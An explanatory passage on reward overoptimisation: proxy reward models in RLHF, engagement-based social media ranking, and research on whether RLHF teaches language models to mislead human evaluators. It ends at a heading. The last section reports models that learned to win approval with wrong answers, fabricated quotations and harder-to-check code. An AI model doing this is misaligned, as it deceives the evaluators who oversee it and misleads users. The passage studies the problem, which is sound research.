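One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Of 100 answers, the proxy's top choice was a sentence about a tornado. The proxy scored it much higher than the sponge, while the gold model correctly scored it lower, at −0.34. Of 30,000 answers, the proxy's top choice was a sentence about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. But the gold model, which the experiment used as its standard of truth, scored this answer at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

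Results for single prompts vary a lot, so the riddle proves little about the averages, but it does show what the method can't detect. The gold model stands in for human labellers, so the curves measure only the loss from a proxy predicting the labels imperfectly. They leave out any loss from the labels differing from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and give the robot hand as an example. The gold model and the proxies were also the same kind of model, so they may have made some of the same mistakes. An answer that both wrongly scored highly would count as a success, so the real decline might begin earlier than the curves suggest.

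### A rare answer with the top score

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans gives a small example of how the decline happens. A system can give three answers to a prompt. An answer's true quality is the probability that it is acceptable. The proxy score weights true quality at 60% and an irrelevant feature, which the third answer has a lot of, at 40%.

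| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Gans shows that strong enough optimisation drives the system to the third answer. The effect of best-of-n is a matter of own arithmetic from his numbers. Selection returns the third answer whenever it appears among the n samples, which has a probability of $1 - 0.98^n$. It returns the second only if all n samples are the second, which has a probability of $0.49^n$. Otherwise it returns the first. The average true quality is therefore

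$$0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.98^n - 0.3 \times 0.49^n$$

| Samples n | Chance of the third answer | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

A few samples are enough to replace the second answer with the first, which improves true quality. The third answer is rare, so selection needs many samples to find it regularly. True quality peaks at n = 4, and from n = 19 onwards selection does worse than taking a single answer at random. The proxy score rises throughout, but from n = 4 to n = 100 it rises by only 0.024 while true quality falls by 0.378.

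Across the system's starting answers, the correlation between this proxy's score and quality is about 0.88, so few people would have suspected a problem with it from ordinary answers.

Gans argues that when people's objectives may change, it is often better to leave a general system as it is and select among its outputs afterwards, which keeps open options that training would close. But the table already covers such a system, with no retraining, so selecting afterwards does not protect against a mistake in the score.

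### When the decline does not happen

Optimising against an imperfect proxy does not always make quality rise and then fall. In the simplest counterexample, from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), the proxy adds the same amount to every answer's true score, so every score is wrong but the best answer still ranks first. Wahi reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) analysed selection among outputs and distinguished four possible patterns. As optimisation increases, quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

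Small changes to Gans's example produce the other three. If the third answer's proxy score is 0.55, the proxy still wrongly ranks it above the second answer but no longer above the first, and quality rises towards 0.9. If the proxy instead scores the second answer highest and the third lowest, quality falls from the start, from 0.743 towards 0.6. In the last case, the proxy scores the third answer highest and the first lowest, and the third is a rare excellent answer with a quality of 1. Quality first falls from 0.755 to about 0.65 at n = 4, because selection replaces the good common answer with the mediocre one. It then rises to about 0.95 at n = 100, because a larger sample is more likely to include the excellent answer.

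In that last case, anyone who stopped at the first sign of trouble would miss the improvement. The outcome at high pressure depends on the answers the proxy ranks highest, and people may have labelled almost none of these.

### Errors with heavy tails

With millions of possible answers, the question becomes how often very large errors occur. Gao and colleagues work out a simple case. An answer's score is its true quality X plus an error Z, the two are independent, and both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If both have an average of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

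$$s \times \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, half of any increase in the score is a real gain in quality. Quality rises less than the score, but it never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors in their experiments must have been of another kind, because the gold score did fall. They mainly blame answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout those data, the proxy goes on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

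Errors can also be independent of quality but have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values, though rare, are far more common than under a bell curve. For example, if the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², one answer in a hundred has an error above 10. If quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a true quality above 10 is less than one in a hundred billion billion. An answer that scores well above 10 therefore almost certainly owes its score to error, and its true quality is about average. As selection gets stronger, the quality of the selected answers rises at first and then falls back to about average. It ends up lower only if large errors tend to come with bad answers, as they do in Gans's example.

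A KL penalty gives little protection in this case. A policy could raise its average score by at least 10 through errors alone if it drew 1% of its answers from those with errors above 1,000, which make up one in a million of the starting answers. The KL divergence would be only about 0.08. If it instead drew 0.1% of its answers from those with errors above 10,000, the gain would be at least as large and the KL divergence only about 0.01. Using rarer and larger errors can make the penalty arbitrarily small, and the answers do not improve at all. Researchers call this "catastrophic Goodhart". With a lighter tail, in which the chance of an error above t is $e^{-t}$, both strategies have a KL divergence of about 10, so the penalty is effective against them.

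This argument concerns what a KL penalty permits. Training still has to find those very rare answers, and if the reward model's scores have a maximum, its errors are limited too.

### Scores that correlate with quality at the start

Most reward models are correlated proxies, meaning that their scores go up and down with true quality across the starting policy's answers. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan study such scores in *Correlated Proxies* (2025). Gans's example shows that a correlation of 0.88 at the start does not prevent a collapse. But the correlation does provide some guarantee if the policy stays close to its starting point, by a suitable measure of closeness.

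One such measure is the chi-squared divergence χ². For each answer, square its new probability and divide by its starting probability, then add up the results and subtract 1. If ρ is the correlation at the start, and gains are measured in standard deviations of the starting answers, a standard inequality gives

$$\text{gain in quality} \;\ge\; \rho \times \text{gain in score} \;-\; \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$$

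In Gans's example, this guarantees a quality of at least 0.795 for the best of 4; the actual quality is 0.844. For the best of 16, it guarantees only 0.739, slightly less than the starting quality, so a cautious developer would stop before reaching 16.

Chi-squared divergence gives a better warning here because it rises sharply when a rare answer becomes common. Between n = 4 and n = 100, it rises from 0.8 to 37, while the KL divergence rises from 0.5 to 3.1. In the example with heavy tails, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 for both routes, so moving to rarer errors doesn't make the change look smaller. To use the inequality, developers need the correlation with true quality, which they can estimate only if someone can judge the starting answers correctly.

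### Stopping early and KL limits

The obvious remedy is to stop optimising when quality peaks, as Neth's "chill optimization" does. This requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's score. Stiennon and colleagues had one because they asked labellers to judge policies at many levels of optimisation, which takes much less labelling than judging every answer in training.

A KL penalty is the more common tool. In their main test of it, Gao and colleagues found that it did no more than early stopping. Runs with different penalties had the same gold score when they reached the same KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made the run converge sooner. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising the gold score, which made the proxy more misleading. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the details of training.

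With Gans's three answers, average quality depends heavily on the weight of the penalty. Ideal training with a weight of 0.04 gives an average quality of 0.86, slightly better than the best that selection can do. A weight of 0.005 gives 0.55, because the third answer's small advantage in score then exceeds the penalty. A weight of 1 gives 0.75, so the policy is safe but has hardly improved. The proxy scores don't show which weight is right.

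### Several reward models, and new labels

Developers can also train several reward models on the same task and combine their scores. One cautious rule gives each answer the lowest score that any model assigns. Suppose three models give the same scores to Gans's first two answers but give the third 0.64, 0.55 and 0.50. The lowest score puts the third answer below the first, so quality keeps rising towards 0.9 as selection uses more samples. If all three models have learned to reward the irrelevant feature, they all score the third answer above 0.62, and the rule does not change which answer is selected.

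*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites three studies for the view that ensembles and similar cautious adjustments can reduce the harm from overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues, in the title of one of these studies, write that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble helps with the errors on which its members differ, but models trained on the same labels will share any mistake that comes from those labels.

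New labels address the problem more directly. At the start, the third answer makes up one in fifty outputs, so people will rarely have compared it with anything. After selection among 16 samples, it makes up more than one in four. If developers collect new comparisons at that point, people will see it often and mark it down, and the next reward model can learn to give it a low score. Stiennon and colleagues did this, adding comparisons of summaries from newly optimised policies to the data for later reward models.

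Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta \, d \ln k$$

With this formula, four stages would let the policy go four times as far before the gold score peaked, and the peak would be four times as high. This projection is optimistic because it assumes that every new reward model is as good for the improved policy as the first was for the original. Better answers may be harder to tell apart, and the formula must fail when the stages become very short.

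### How much optimisation a dataset supports

A developer with a fixed number of comparisons would like to know in advance how far to go. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If K is the KL divergence a developer allows and M is the number of comparisons, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

They derive it from a model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. The K part arises because a policy close to its starting point can't concentrate on the very best answers, even if those answers are known. The M part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. The best the policy can do is choose the best answer it has data on, and the highest of m draws from a bell curve grows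 only as the square root of ln m.

The practical advice is to increase K with the logarithm of M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, while a larger one brings no further gain in the model and risks overoptimisation with a real reward model. Under this rule, more data helps little, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

To test this prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach by selecting among up to 8,192 answers. With noise-free labels and the smallest proxy, the predicted curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve proportional to the square root of M and 57% for a straight line.

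The evidence is therefore strong for slow growth but weaker for the exact rule. A curve in ln M, without the square root, accounted for 99.0%. It also fit slightly better for the smallest proxy when Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results don't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

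The theory gives a ceiling but explains little about the fall in quality beyond it. Its proofs use an ideal proxy that scores each answer at its expected quality given the data. Such a proxy gives average scores to answers the data contain no information about, so optimising it never lowers quality on average. A real reward model can give its highest score to an unfamiliar answer, as the small proxy did with the tornado. The experiments, like Gao and colleagues', also treat another model's scores as the truth. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and with trained policies as future work.

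## Engagement and value in a social media feed

Gao and colleagues could check each proxy against a gold score. A company that runs a social media feed has no comparable score, because users rarely say which posts they were glad to see. It has a huge record of what users did, and it ranks posts by what it predicts they will do next.

When someone opens the app, models trained on past behaviour estimate how likely this user is to click on each candidate post, reply to it, share it and so on. The company multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

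$$\text{score} = w_{\text{click}}\,P(\text{click}) + w_{\text{reply}}\,P(\text{reply}) + \dots$$

In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

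All these acts can be evidence that a user values a post, but people also click to find out what a post is about, reply because it made them angry and watch videos they can't resist. Suppose a user values 40% of the posts she sees, and clicks on half of those and on 40% of the rest. Out of 100 posts, she clicks on 20 that she values and 24 that she doesn't, so a click raises the probability that she values a post from 40% to only 45%. Suppose she replies to 10% of the posts she values and to 15% of the others, because she likes to argue. That makes 4 replies to posts she values and 9 to posts she doesn't, so a reply lowers the probability from 40% to 31%.

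If a click has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of w, the posts she values score 0.5 + 0.1w on average and the others 0.4 + 0.15w. When w is above 2, the feed tends to rank the posts she doesn't value above the ones she does. For this user, a reply should lower a post's score, but the company can't work that out from clicks and replies alone.

### Measuring value with an anchor

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) treats value as a latent variable V, as social scientists do with quality of life or political ideology. V is 1 if the user values the item and 0 if not. The ranking score is P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user values an item given everything she did with it. This score replaces the weighted sum, so nobody has to choose weights.

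As with the canteen records, behaviour alone can't determine this probability. Milli, Belli and Hardt therefore choose one behaviour, which they call the anchor, and assume how likely it is that a user who does it values the item. Their anchor is Twitter's "See less often" control. They assume that nobody uses it on something they value, so P(V = 1 | See less often) = 0.

The anchor provides a sample of items that users don't value. Suppose the company doesn't know the reply rates in the example above. It sees that the user replies to 13% of all posts, and to 15% of the posts on which she pressed "See less often". If those posts are typical of the ones she doesn't value, she replies to 15% of all the posts she doesn't value. If she values 40% of posts, she must reply to 10% of those, because 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 15% = 13%. The company can then calculate that a reply lowers the probability that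 she values a post from 40% to 31%.

But the posts she marks may not be typical, because people often open something before deciding that they want less of it. Suppose she had clicked on 80% of the posts she marked. The same calculation would use 80% as her click rate for all the posts she doesn't value. Since she clicks on 44% of posts overall, her click rate for the posts she does value would come out as −10%, which is impossible.

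Something similar happened with the real data, which covered three days of users' interactions with tweets that Twitter recommended in notifications, not in the main feed. The simplest model assumed that behaviours were unrelated once value was fixed, and most of its probabilities came out negative. A second model accounted for some behaviours requiring others, such as opening a tweet before replying to it, but still implied that most behaviours were evidence against value. The results became plausible only when a third model let the chance of pressing "See less often" depend on whether the user had clicked on or opened the notification. The table gives the probability of value after each behaviour, starting from 0.5.

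| Behaviour | Second model | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification inside the app | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Following a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Marking the tweet as a favourite | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeting | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Staying on the tweet for over 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |

In the final model, a reply is strong evidence of value, unlike in the invented example. The model also learned combinations that fixed weights can't express. A long stay in the app raised the probability to 0.91 if the user had entered by opening the notification on her phone's home screen. If she was already in the app when she clicked the notification, the probability was only 0.64, since she might have stayed anyway.

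### When the anchor is biased or becomes a target

The method makes three assumptions about the anchor. A user's chance of pressing the button must depend on whether she values the item, whatever else she has done. Pressing it must not influence her other behaviour. And once she has pressed it, the company must learn nothing more about value from knowing whether she had first seen, clicked on or opened the notification.

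The company also needs to know how often people open notifications they value and how often they open ones they don't. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated this by comparing notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm. They assumed users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call the approach heuristic and warn that if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, users might click on its choices more often for reasons unrelated to value.

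A biased anchor can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the user who likes to argue is half as likely to press "See less often" on a post she doesn't value if she has replied to it, because she wants to see the answers. Then she has replied to only about 8% of the posts she marks, not 15%. The calculation would put her reply rate for posts she values at about 20%, and a reply would seem to raise the probability that she values a post to 63%, when the true figure is still 31%. The Twitter model assumes that a reply has no influence of its own on whether the user presses the button, so its high figure for replies depends on that assumption being right.

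Other anchors have problems too. Milli, Belli and Hardt point out that people mark a tweet as a favourite not only to show approval but also to save it for later or to end a conversation. Meta, which owns Facebook, reports that some users like a post and then ask to see fewer posts of that kind.

The anchor may also stop working once a company ranks by the resulting score. The feed would show fewer posts that lead people to press the button. The unwanted posts that remained would be the ones people put up with or can't stop reading, and the few that people still marked would no longer be typical of unwanted posts. Users who learned that the button reduces a post's reach might also press it on opponents' posts that they had read with interest. Milli, Belli and Hardt suggest refitting the model regularly because behaviour changes. Watching a video, for example, presumably became weaker evidence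 that a user valued it when Twitter started playing videos automatically. Refitting can correct for such changes, but only as long as pressing the button still means the same thing.

A measure of something that nobody observes is also hard to test. Milli, Belli and Hardt mainly checked whether the behaviours came out in a sensible order. They did not report whether engagement rose, since the measure was supposed to differ from engagement. The ordering check is fairly weak evidence, because they had already changed the model when its earlier results looked wrong. They propose stronger tests, such as whether the score predicts users' survey answers and whether fewer people complain or leave when it guides recommendations, but they report no results for these.

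### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In a later study, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and, for comparison, the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

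The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | no clear change |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets chosen for engagement were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side. They left readers feeling worse about their opponents (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08). Twitter's internal tests had found that the engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, but for political tweets, the ranking went against what people said they wanted.

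The difference in stated wishes was small, though. If "no" counts as −1, "indifferent" as 0 and "yes" as 1, political tweets averaged 0.52 in the chronological timeline and 0.47 in the engagement timeline. Users still wanted most of the tweets they saw. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one period. The algorithm also influenced the chronological timeline, since people choose whom to follow partly from what it has shown them.

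Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that follows stated preferences. From the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated, they kept the ten the user most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement ranking, and they made readers happier. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking. A feed that follows stated preferences might therefore show people fewer opposing views.

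The result might differ with a larger pool of tweets. The engagement ranking had selected about half of this pool, which may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. Milli and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Many tweets had the same rating, and breaking these ties in favor of the less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without adding tweets from the reader's own side. This adds a second aim to the ranking, and someone other than the user has to choose that aim.

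### Chips, salad and the next post

People sometimes spend more time on posts they say they want less. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take them away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

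In their model, each user has an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2, which looks ahead. Every item costs the user W, the value of what she could have done elsewhere in the same time. While system 2 is interested, an item also gives her a benefit of v on average. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Whenever an item appeals to system 1, which happens with probability p, she moves on to the next one automatically, even if system 2 wants to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". If she visits at all, the expected number of items she views and her expected utility are

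$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the time when the user's system 2 is interested, and the second covers the time when she would like to stop but doesn't. System 2 decides whether she visits, so she stays away if her expected utility would be negative. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

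| Content | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: q = 0.8, p = 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish: p = 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish still: p = 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Most engaging: p = 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Any more moreish | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer: q = 0.9, p = 0 | 10 | 10 |

A company that sees only session length can't distinguish the fourth row from the last. Sessions in both are twice as long as at the starting point, but in one the user gets no benefit and in the other the benefit has doubled. If the company keeps making the content more moreish, engagement rises steadily until the user abruptly quits.

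The company in this model wants to help its users, but it mistakes their behaviour for their preferences, and changing its business model would not correct that. Some moreishness can be good for the user, because gripping content may also be more enjoyable. If v equals 2 + 0.8p, rising from 2 as the content becomes more moreish, the user is best off at p = 0.5, with a utility of 6. Maximising engagement still pushes p past that point, and her utility falls to zero.

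*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) models which items people choose, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues model how long people stay. Each item has an enrichment u, its real value to the user, and a temptation t, its immediate appeal. The user picks the option, on or off the platform, with the highest λu + (1 − λ)t, where λ is the weight she gives to enrichment. Suppose λ is 0.25 and her alternative to the platform this evening is online gambling.

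| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Result if the platform recommends only this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long historical film | 10 | 1 | 3.25 | She gambles and gets 0 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | She watches it and gets 6 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7.00 | She watches them and gets 1 |
| Gambling (outside the platform) | 0 | 6 | 4.50 | |

Recommending the most enriching item fails here because the user won't choose it. One of the paper's three authors once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight. Adding the cat videos to a list that already has the science show harms her because she will watch them instead. If she would otherwise be studying for an exam, the platform might do best to recommend something dull, or nothing.

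Anwar and colleagues prove that, with full information about items, users and the range of outside options, the best strategy is to recommend whatever gives the highest expected enrichment after accounting for the outside options. To estimate enrichment and temptation from data, they assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one. Their method beat the alternatives in simulations, including one built from real film ratings. But the simulated users behaved as the model assumes, so the results don't show that real viewers would benefit. Anwar and colleagues also say that the model suits YouTube or Netflix better than a social feed, where people consume a post almost as soon as they see it.

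### The revealed-preference objection

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, and a defender of engagement ranking can do the same. Watching a video takes time, whereas answering a survey requires giving up nothing, and the answer may describe the person someone would like to be. On this view, a user who asks for less politics and then reads it every evening really wants politics, and a company that overrides her clicks is being paternalistic.

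The objection is right about some content. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement and utility both rise with q if system 1 plays no part. The audit also found that users liked the posts chosen by the engagement ranking slightly better overall. Clicks carry some information about what users want, and a feed that ignored them would probably be worse.

People's behaviour doesn't reveal a single set of preferences. Someone may scroll until two in the morning and then delete the app at breakfast. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of Quickflix, an online DVD rental service, whose customers did not watch films in the order in which they had requested them. Their choices in advance conflicted with their choices on the night. Treating clicks as the true preference assumes that choices made in the moment matter more. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Mindermann and Armstrong describe,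 and so is the opposite assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly take the reflective system's preferences to be the person's actual ones.

As some evidence for their choice, they cite experiments in which people who were induced to stop using social media seemed no less happy, and in some cases happier. These results are hard to explain if time on a platform reliably measures its value to users, although they don't show which posts were to blame.

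Survey respondents may give answers that make them look good, but the audit's participants did not simply do that. They asked for fewer tweets from their political opponents, which someone trying to appear fair-minded would be unlikely to say, so it is more likely that they meant it. Their answers also show that the preferences people state on reflection can be bad for public debate.

### Feeds ranked by something else

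Companies have begun to use survey answers in their rankings. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a change to Facebook's short-video feed. Every day, the company asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It trains a model to predict the answers and adds the prediction to the ranking formula, alongside the engagement predictions. Meta's earlier rules of thumb were right 48.3% of the time when they indicated that a video matched someone's interests, compared with 63.2% for the new model.

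In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. These are the company's own figures. It trained and tested the system on much the same judgements, as Ouyang and colleagues did with their labellers, so neither step would detect videos that people rate highly and later regret watching. The rise in engagement is consistent with better recommendations but can't confirm them, for the reason shown in Kleinberg and colleagues' table.

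Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, might be a better test of value than engagement, because in that model the reflective system decides whether to visit. It is still only a proxy, since people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives, as *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes a survey-based score that raised both engagement and retention in large tests on a social media platform, while reducing exposure to low-quality content. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues say in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) that several platforms have found at least one survey model that correlates with long-term retention, though other surveys did not. They knew of no clear public evidence for this at the time.

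Researchers outside the companies can use browser extensions to change what people see. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used a language model to label the basic human values that tweets express and reordered people's own feeds accordingly. Participants could tell the new feeds from X's engagement feed more often than by chance, so the method changes a feed noticeably, but this doesn't show that people are better off with it.

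*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test so far. It randomly assigned 9,386 people in the United States to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Two of the alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. A third added news from reliable sources. The other two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenge stereotypes about each party and the other with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

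Averaged over all five, political hostility fell slightly. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. Stray and colleagues note that an earlier experiment on X by Piccardi and others, which moved hostile political posts lower in the feed, had a similar effect of 2.1 points after ten days. By contrast, Gauthier and others found no change when they switched users of X between its algorithmic and chronological feeds, so removing the engagement ranking may matter less than what replaces it.

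Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. The increase on X suggests that its own ranking wasn't maximising time on the site, at least among these users, who were all on desktop computers.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on average. The decline came mainly from two feeds, one that added news and one that challenged stereotypes. The feed with added news also clearly reduced hostility, so it did some good for society but was slightly less pleasant to use. The only other feed that clearly reduced hostility promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage, and its users reported no clear decline in their experience. None of the alternative feeds had a detectable effect on well-being.

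These rankings also rely on learned evaluators. Google's classifiers scored posts for qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and language models judged whether a post would appeal to both parties. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, partly because people who post would have a reason to be more constructive. But they would also have a reason to learn what kinds of posts a classifier wrongly scores as compassionate. The experiment couldn't test this, because it changed the feeds of a few thousand readers and gave the people writing posts no reason to adapt.

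## Wrong answers that persuade human evaluators

Researchers can check an answer to a programming problem or a question about a story, but they can't look up whether a user valued a post in her feed. Tasks with right answers therefore let them compare what people approve of with what is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for language models before and after RLHF. Gao and colleagues' experiment could not measure the gap between approval and correctness because it had no human evaluators.

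### Two tasks with known answers

The first task uses QUALITY, a set of questions about texts that average 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Three to five people working without a time limit had settled the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept that answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the language model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. In the second task, from the APPS benchmark, the model had to write a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

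Wen and colleagues started with two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder. They first trained the models to imitate good answers and then applied reinforcement learning. For the questions, they tried two reward models. They trained the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models, and the task-specific one on people's judgements of answers and arguments about such texts.

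The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to assign rewards instead. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the rule gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 to the rest. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). The correlation between the evaluators' verdicts and whether the programs were actually correct was only 0.49.

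Thirty-five experienced readers hired through a freelancing site, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers. They had three minutes per question and could consult the text. Ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and no evaluator knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They rated their confidence that an output was correct at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

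### Approval and correctness separate

Approval can rise without any gain in correctness. If c is the share of outputs that are correct, then

$$\text{approval} = c \times (\text{share of correct outputs accepted}) + (1-c) \times (\text{share of wrong outputs accepted})$$

Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and evaluators accept 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then 55%. If the wrong ones become more convincing and evaluators accept 60% of them, the approval rate rises to 65%, and a developer who sees only that rate will think the model has improved.

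Wen and colleagues found this pattern in all three settings. The evaluators' verdicts changed much more than correctness, which barely moved. The table shows the change in approval in percentage points and the other results as percentages before and after RLHF.

| Setting | Approval | Verdicts that were mistaken | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
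| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the problems did not become harder to judge. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Their error rate also rose much more than their approval rate. Since correctness barely changed, they must have been rejecting more right answers as well as accepting more wrong ones.

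Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. They also tried at least as hard. Those judging answers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

After the model was trained with RLHF, evaluators were also more often 100% confident in wrong answers about the texts. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers know how easily they miss a bug. These results are preliminary, and the payment scheme discouraged evaluators from choosing 50%, so the figures aren't true probabilities.

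### What made the wrong outputs convincing

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and an argument might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their fallacies harder to spot. One wrong answer, about funding for open-access journals, included fabricated quotations from economic studies with figures in the billions, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. In other cases, the model quoted real passages that seemed to support the wrong option, which could mislead even evaluators who checked the quotations against the text.

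The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators couldn't follow the logic, so they relied on their own tests. One evaluator was completely confident in a program that passed all four of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. If the four tests had been a random sample of the official ones, the program would have had about one chance in 200 of passing them all. The evaluator's tests must therefore have been much easier than the official ones, as the tests in the reward were.

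Wen and colleagues call this "U-sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", because the developers didn't intend it. Like the robot hand's hovering, it doesn't require the model to intend anything.

### Training on correctness itself

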